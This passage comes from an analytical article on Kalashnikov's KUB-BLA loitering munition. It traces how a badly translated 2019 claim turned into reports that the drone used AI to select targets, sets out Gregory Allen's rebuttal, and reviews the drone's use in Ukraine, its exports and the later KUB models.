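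The commentary ends with a call to invest heavily in counter-drone technology. One of the firms it recommends is WhiteFox Defense, a Californian start-up whose system can take over a drone in flight. My Dear Drone's *Interview With Brett Velicovich On Counter-Drone And His Role In Whitefox Company* introduces Velicovich as the firm's new strategic adviser. The interview is undated, but in it he mentions a December funding round, apparently the one that WhiteFox Defense's *In The News* lists for December 2018. He could therefore have taken the post before or after he wrote the commentary, and Defense One's note on him does not mention it. He also had an older interest in the drone business, having described himself in Defense One's *I Could Kill You with a Consumer Drone* (2017) as someone who "now sells drones for a living". These ties are a reason to treat his recommendation with caution,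 though they do not make his forecast wrong.

iHLS's *Kalashnikov Expected to Manufacture and Deliver New “Suicide Drone”* soon repeated Velicovich's forecast about the three countries and his praise of WhiteFox without adding evidence.

### How far the AK-47 comparison holds

The Western Journal explains the rifle's success by its simplicity. It has few moving parts, so a barely trained conscript can use it, and its cheap materials allowed factories to make roughly 76 million. It also helped that the Soviet Union let allied countries manufacture the rifle, and that a Kalashnikov lasts for decades and can pass through several wars and many owners. Sly mentioned that the Pentagon was still buying second-hand ones for its allies in Syria and Afghanistan.

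The KUB-BLA may well be easy to use, because its operator needs no runway and never has to land it. It has little else in common with the AK-47. A loitering munition works only once, so every attack reduces the stock. Even at a tenth of the Harpy's reported price, each attack would cost $7,000. Unused drones can be passed on, but their batteries age, and a new owner also needs the catapult and probably a control station, whereas a rifle needs only cartridges. Kalashnikov had not announced any foreign production, and Russian companies need the state's permission to export weapons. The Russian government might grant that permission freely, as Velicovich expected, but it would at least choose the first buyers, which nobody has been able to do with the AK-47 for a long time.

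The improvised drones that Waters described are more like the AK-47 than the KUB-BLA is. Many companies make the parts, anyone can buy them, and no single government controls the supply. If cheap precision weapons were going to spread as the AK-47 had, shop-bought drones were more likely to be the way it happened. Islamic State was using them well before Kalashnikov showed the KUB-BLA in Abu Dhabi.

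### The missing question about autonomy

Hardly anyone in these months asked whether the drone would choose its own targets. Aviation Today was an exception, setting the unveiling beside the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons planned for late March. It quoted Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who had written in November 2018, three months before the KUB-BLA appeared, that such weapons "for the first time allow a complete removal of the human from decision-making". The article's other expert, Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center in Moscow, had estimated in 2016 that Russian drone designers were about 15 years behind the Americans. Aviation Today connected the drone with autonomy by stating that loitering munitions in general have sensors to detect and attack targets independently, which is true of the Harpy but not of operator-controlled models. It did not discuss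 Kalashnikov's sentence about images.

Other writers described how the drone was aimed, but their accounts differed. Atlamazoglou wrote that an operator guides it to the target or that it follows a "pre-inserted targeting package", which is close to the plainest reading of the release. Reporting from the fair for Aviation Week, Trimble wrote in *Kalashnikov Unveils New Small Loitering Munition* that the aircraft could "scout for targets and then attack them", which leaves open whether a person does the scouting through its camera. Military Review wrote that the drone found its target independently. Litôvkin's source said that the drone carried both a camera and a bomb, which would rule out a separate surveillance aircraft as the only source of the image, but the same source priced the drone at $100.

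None of them could have settled the matter from a half-scale model and a page of text, neither of which showed what the drone's software did with images.

Kalashnikov had earlier announced a range of combat robots that used AI to identify targets and make independent decisions. According to *KalashnikovGroup*, from DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the announcement revived the debate over autonomous weapons. Journalists therefore had a precedent for a story about AI, and the company was evidently willing to advertise such a capability when it thought it had one. Few reporters made the connection in 2019, which suggests that they did not see the release as a claim about AI, though many may simply have paid no attention to the sentence on targeting. The AI reading that CSIS disputes came only in 2022.

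## How the image claim became an AI claim, and what later evidence shows

The belief that the KUB-BLA recognises its targets with AI grew out of two texts from 2019: the Popular Mechanics article about an "uploaded" image, and ZALA's announcement of a different product, an image-recognition system for its drones. Over the next three years, writers combined the two and dropped some of the original doubts.

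### AIVI and the reports from PAX

ZALA presented the system, called Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification (AIVI), in August 2019 at MAKS, an air show near Moscow. Several cameras together cover everything below the aircraft, and onboard software finds objects in the video and sorts them by class and type. The developers told TASS (2019) that AIVI could classify more than 1,000 objects at once without sending large amounts of data to the ground, and that it let a drone monitor 60 times as much area in one flight. AIVI is technically target recognition, but ZALA offered it as a way to reduce an operator's workload and did not connect it to a warhead.

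Neither ZALA Aero's *NEW TECHNOLOGY BASED ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AIVI* (2019) nor a second promotional text, ZALA Aero's *Keeping up with the times*, mentions the KUB-BLA. The uses ZALA listed include aerial reconnaissance, searches for missing people, and the detection of fires, oil spills and illegal dumps. The English release says AIVI works "in conjunction with existing primary targets", which makes a search tool sound like a weapon. UAS Vision (2019) printed the same sentence with "main target loads", so the translator probably mistranslated the Russian term for a payload, as in the KUB-BLA release.

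The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, listed the weapon in *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) in November 2019. The report rated 50 arms producers and put Rostec among the 30 of "high concern", with the "KYB" and the Lancet as examples of Rostec's work. Companies received this rating if they worked on relevant technology, had no apparent policy on human control and did not answer PAX's survey in a meaningful way, so it was not a finding about the KUB-BLA's software. Boeing and Lockheed Martin received the same rating.

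The more influential text, *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), came two years later as a preliminary report for the campaign's research project with PAX. Kayser wrote that, "according to Kalashnikov", an operator could upload an image of the intended type of target, and that the drone "reportedly" had AI visual identification capable of "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". The endnotes support these claims less well than the wording suggests. For the uploaded image, Kayser cited Popular Mechanics, not Kalashnikov, and the magazine had followed its statement with "If true", as the RNT Foundation copy shows. For the AI, Kayser cited an October 2019 article by Dmitry Fediushko in Jane's International Defence Review. The article's title refers to ZALA's "AI-driven detection system" and a drone assembly facility. Fediushko may have linked that system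 to the KUB-BLA, but the title and date suggest that the article was mainly about AIVI, which ZALA had shown in August.

Kayser also paraphrased ZALA's product page for the KUB in two different ways. In the overview of the weapon, Kayser wrote that the target coordinates come from the operator or "from the targeting payload", which is a camera. In the summary of its autonomy, Kayser cited the same page for coordinates "acquired through automatic target recognition", which adds target-recognition software to the camera.

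Kayser warned that the report relied on public information and that promotional literature often leaves the real extent of automation unclear. Kayser also concluded that most of the ten weapons in the report still allowed a human to decide at the point of attack, and did not argue that all ten were autonomous. But these warnings are in the introduction and conclusion, so a reader who looked up only the page on the KUB would have missed them.

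### The wreck in Kyiv

In March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, photographs of a damaged drone spread on Telegram and Twitter. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, described it lying upside down on a Kyiv street, with its nose crushed, its rear propeller twisted and its explosive charge intact. Weapons experts identified it as a KUB-BLA. According to Army Technology, Ukraine said it had shot one down in the city's Podilskyi district, but Kahn wrote that the one in the photographs might have malfunctioned.

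On 15 March, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher affiliated with an American consortium for the study of terrorism, wrote about the pictures in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (Kallenborn, 2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He cited PAX, which he said was citing Jane's, but merged Kayser's two claims into one, writing that soldiers upload an image to the drone, which then recognises and classifies objects using AI. The merged sentence describes a single working system and attributes all of it to Jane's, although Kayser had taken the claim about the uploaded image from Popular Mechanics. Kallenborn concluded that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield".

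He did hedge, and Daily Kos' *Ukraine update* (2022) quotes his condition, "Assuming open-source analysts are right", which concerned their identification of the wreck. 21st Century Tech's *Russia May Have Used an Artificial Intelligence Killer Drone in Ukraine*, a summary of his article, adds that nobody had yet determined whether the drone was using AI to choose targets, and that a similar drone downed in Syria in 2019 had not been operating autonomously. These caveats leave open how Russian soldiers used the drone in Kyiv, but they presuppose that it had an autonomous mode.

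The claim reached a larger audience through WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022). The magazine reported that ZALA's promotional material credited the KUB-BLA with "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". The AIVI announcement that UAS Vision printed in 2019 uses almost the same words to describe AIVI. WIRED also wrote that ZALA had first demonstrated the KUB-BLA at a Russian air show in 2019. ZALA launched AIVI at that show, so the magazine had probably confused that launch with the KUB-BLA's unveiling in Abu Dhabi.

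WIRED warned that it was "unclear if the drone may have been operated in this way in Ukraine" and quoted several sceptics. Samuel Bendett, a Russian military expert at the American think tank CNA, doubted that Russia would release a highly autonomous drone into such a chaotic environment. If human forces with sophisticated ways to gather information could not make sense of the battlefield, he asked, "then how could a drone?" This is a good reason for a commander to distrust such a weapon, but Russian commanders had taken many other bad risks that month. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania questioned the capability itself. He said that makers of loitering drones talk up autonomy that often amounts to flight corrections and manoeuvres to hit a target a human operator has identified. This capability is target lock, which would fit the KUB-BLA's sales literature as well as AI does.

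The claim became more definite as it was repeated. Kahn, writing in Fortune on 29 March, attributed the claim about the uploaded image to ZALA itself and added that the operator could load the image before launch, after which the drone would "autonomously locate similar targets". In the main text, however, Kahn still described an operator who decides whether to attack. Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* reported Kallenborn's point that it might be nearly impossible to tell whether AI or a remote pilot had guided a drone to its target.

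Army Technology, a trade site, dropped the attribution and stated as fact that the drone incorporates AIVI. It also credited the drone with AIVI's sixty-fold increase in coverage. That figure makes sense for a reusable surveillance drone with a set of cameras. On an expendable drone with a total payload of 3 kg, the extra cameras would take weight from the warhead and be destroyed with it. Army Technology also changed ZALA's "objects" to "targets" and wrote that AIVI improves the drone's "lethality", a word that does not appear in ZALA's release. Common Dreams was still quoting this description after a detailed rebuttal had appeared.

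### Allen's rebuttal

Gregory Allen, who directed the AI governance project at CSIS, disputed WIRED's claim. He argued that it depended on two pieces of evidence, the AIVI release and the 2019 KUB-BLA announcement, and that neither supported it.

Allen wrote that the Russian AIVI release never mentions the KUB-BLA or military applications and that ZALA marketed the system to industry and agriculture. He was right about the KUB-BLA but slightly overstated the point about military applications, because the English release lists aerial reconnaissance first among the uses, as did the developers when they spoke to TASS. Reconnaissance can be civilian, but it is also a common military task. Even so, software that helps a reconnaissance crew notice a truck is very different from software that decides to attack one.

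He added a technical reason to doubt that ZALA could simply move AIVI into a weapon. Recognition software works well only if its training pictures resemble the images it will process in use. A company can collect pictures of pipelines and forests from its customers, but it has few chances to photograph enemy vehicles in peacetime. This is a weaker obstacle in Ukraine than in most wars, because much of the Ukrainian army's equipment in early 2022 was of Soviet design and Russian engineers could have photographed similar vehicles in their own depots. Software trained on those pictures might have recognised a tank, but it would have had trouble telling a Ukrainian one from a Russian one.

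Allen argued that the sentence about coordinates and images fits many precision weapons that use no advanced AI. An operator selects a target in the video, and the weapon stays locked on and flies to it. He compared this with heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin and the Stinger, which have processed thermal images for decades and do not count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's "select and engage" test. His argument agrees with the more natural readings of the English texts, but the drone could still have used AI even though the sentence doesn't require it.

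As positive evidence, Allen cited a Rostec executive who had called the KUB-BLA a "domestic analogue" of the Orbiter 1K, an Israeli loitering munition that looks nearly identical. The Orbiter 1K's operators pick targets from its video at a ground control station. If the Russian drone worked the same way, a person would choose its targets too. But descriptions of the Orbiter 1K also include a mode in which it searches an area and finds a target unaided. A Russian equivalent might have had either mode, both or neither, since drones with similar airframes can run different software. The executive may also have meant only that the two drones have the same size and purpose.

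Allen also argued that Kalashnikov would have advertised AI if the drone had it, since it was promoting the KUB-BLA heavily and had talked openly about a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks. But the absence of a feature from marketing is usually weak evidence that a product lacks it. The 2019 release, for example, omitted even the drone's weight. An army might ask for secrecy, or add software later without a press release. As Kayser noted, some manufacturers stress human control because of the public debate about autonomous weapons.

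However, Kalashnikov does not seem to have been that cautious. It advertised its other loitering munition, the Lancet, as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Since Kalashnikov made this claim for the Lancet but not for the KUB-BLA, it probably saw a difference between them. That comparison is better evidence than the silence alone or the Orbiter. It does not show that the Lancet worked as advertised, and Allen noted that Russian forces had used the Lancet in Syria under remote control.

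Allen's conclusion still holds despite these objections, because it depends mostly on the lack of evidence for the AI claim. Supporters of that claim had a release about a different product and a magazine's reading of a badly translated sentence. Allen accepted that the KUB-BLA might have received an AI upgrade before the invasion, but nobody had produced evidence of one. Even Peace News' *It’s time to stop the drift towards ‘Killer Robots’*, which opposes such weapons, called public knowledge of the drone's autonomy "vague and based on manufacturer's claims".

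Allen was less reassuring about the future. He quoted an unnamed Russian military source who had told the news agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance and strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of NATO equipment, so they could identify it automatically and map its position for a command post. Western deliveries to Ukraine would give Russian engineers pictures for training such systems. Allen also expected both sides to jam the links between drones and their operators, which would make weapons that need no link more attractive.

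### Tests, strikes and exports

In February 2019, Kalashnikov called the drone "successfully tested" and ready for use. According to Army Technology, the export version, the KUB-E, passed its state tests only in November 2021. After the unveiling, Shephard Media reported that Kalashnikov and the Russian Defence Ministry were only about to begin negotiations on possible deliveries. SOFREP's report that front-line units already had the drone as regular equipment in early 2019 is therefore unlikely to be correct. Trial use remains possible, and the drone reportedly lost in Syria that year may have been part of a trial. In November 2021, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was still reporting on the ministry's plans to buy Kalashnikov drones.

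By March 2022 Russian forces had at least some KUBs in Ukraine. That May the Russian Defence Ministry published footage of one attacking an American-made M777 howitzer. The strike doesn't show which guidance method the drone used, because a towed gun has to stay in one place while firing, which makes it a reasonable target for a drone that flies to coordinates.

Lostarmour, a project that catalogues footage from the war, had documented at least 44 uses of KUB drones by December 2023, or about two a month since the first reports from Kyiv 21 months earlier. The true number is probably higher, because soldiers do not film or publish every attack, and they have more reason to publish hits than misses. The total is enough to show that the KUB was in regular use, but not to calculate a hit rate or confirm that the drone was as accurate as Kalashnikov claimed.

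In December 2023 Kalashnikov completed its state order for the drone and sent the ministry a first batch with a more powerful warhead. The change suggests the original charge had proved too small for some targets Russian troops wanted to attack.

Exports were also slow to come. The Russian authorities approved foreign sales in January 2022, and Kalashnikov announced it would begin exporting the drone with Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter. The company called the drone's combination of speed, flight time and payload unique, but Shephard Media's *Reporting on Russia's invasion of Ukraine (podcast)* said this might be false. Army Technology says that Eritrea reportedly received eight drones in May 2022 in return for a planned Russian base. That would be a small sale, and the report needs better support than a single line on a trade site.

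In December 2025 Kalashnikov said it had recently obtained export licences for the KUB-2 and KUB-10, both later models than the KUB-BLA, and had signed large contracts for them. In March 2026 it announced that it had produced a batch of KUB-E munitions for an unnamed foreign customer. These orders came about seven years after IDEX 2019.

### Did the drone carry a camera?

Most of the argument about AI assumes that the KUB-BLA had a camera for recognising objects. Examining wreckage could test this assumption, since a lens, video transmitter or processor may survive a crash. The photographs from Kyiv identify the airframe but do not show what software the drone was running.

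The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined open-source information on recovered wrecks of the Lancet-3, another ZALA weapon, and identified numerous Western parts, including an Nvidia computing module. Such a module can run image-recognition software, but it can also keep a lock on a target that an operator has chosen, so its presence does not show which of these the Lancet-3 used it for. The institute described the Lancet-3 as a weapon that attacks remotely. Its parts list cannot be assumed to match that of the KUB-BLA, which has a different airframe and came with different claims.

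In October 2025 Kalashnikov described the KUB as a munition guided by specified coordinates, which weakens the case that it carried a camera. If that description was true of the 2019 model in service, the drone could not have searched for a truck or followed one that drove away, with or without AI. The "image" in the original sentence might then have come from a separate reconnaissance drone, or it might have described an option that few customers received. Kahn described an operator watching video from the KUB-BLA, which would require a camera, but gave no source. The company's own description deserves more weight, though a manufacturer can use one name for several versions.

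### The newer KUB models

Kalashnikov returned to IDEX in February 2025 with the KUB-2E, which added optics for an operator. The company said the Russian armed forces already used it (Kalra, 2025, *IDEX 2025*). Its intended targets included soldiers, drone launch sites, depots and lightly armoured vehicles. Kalashnikov presented the optics as an addition, which suggests that the original KUB did not give its operator a useful live picture.

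By 2026 others were including AI in their descriptions of the KUB family. *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export* (Khomenko, 2026) describes another version at UMEX, a fair for unmanned systems in the United Arab Emirates. In February Kalashnikov released details of the Kub-10ME, which it said it had created "in record time". Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Kub-10ME*, judged that the design built on the Kub-10E and the original KUB.

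Kalashnikov claims much greater performance for its new weapon, the Kub-10ME. On 9 August 2026 the company's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, told TASS that it would "soon appear on the frontline". *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline’* (Rozouvan, 2026) lists the claims as a range of more than 100 km, a warhead of around 10 kg and a homing seeker supported by AI. The claimed warhead weighs more than three times the entire payload of the 2019 drone. The new seeker's abilities are not evidence of what the KUB-BLA could do in 2019.

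The announcement supports Allen's argument from silence, because Kalashnikov used the term AI once it had a seeker it thought the term fit. The support is modest, since by 2026 almost every arms maker had a commercial reason to use the term. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the matter, accused Kalashnikov of repeating an "export-show playbook". It pointed to the Rus-PE, which the company had presented that year as a new Russian weapon with AI, although it closely resembled the Israeli Hero-90.

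The term "AI-supported" also does not establish who selects the target, since a seeker that only holds a lock through smoke could be described the same way. Kalashnikov pairs the Kub-10ME with the Skat 350M, a drone that scouts for targets and relays radio signals. A relay is most useful if someone on the ground still needs to see the picture and send commands, so the company probably expects an operator to take part in at least some attacks.
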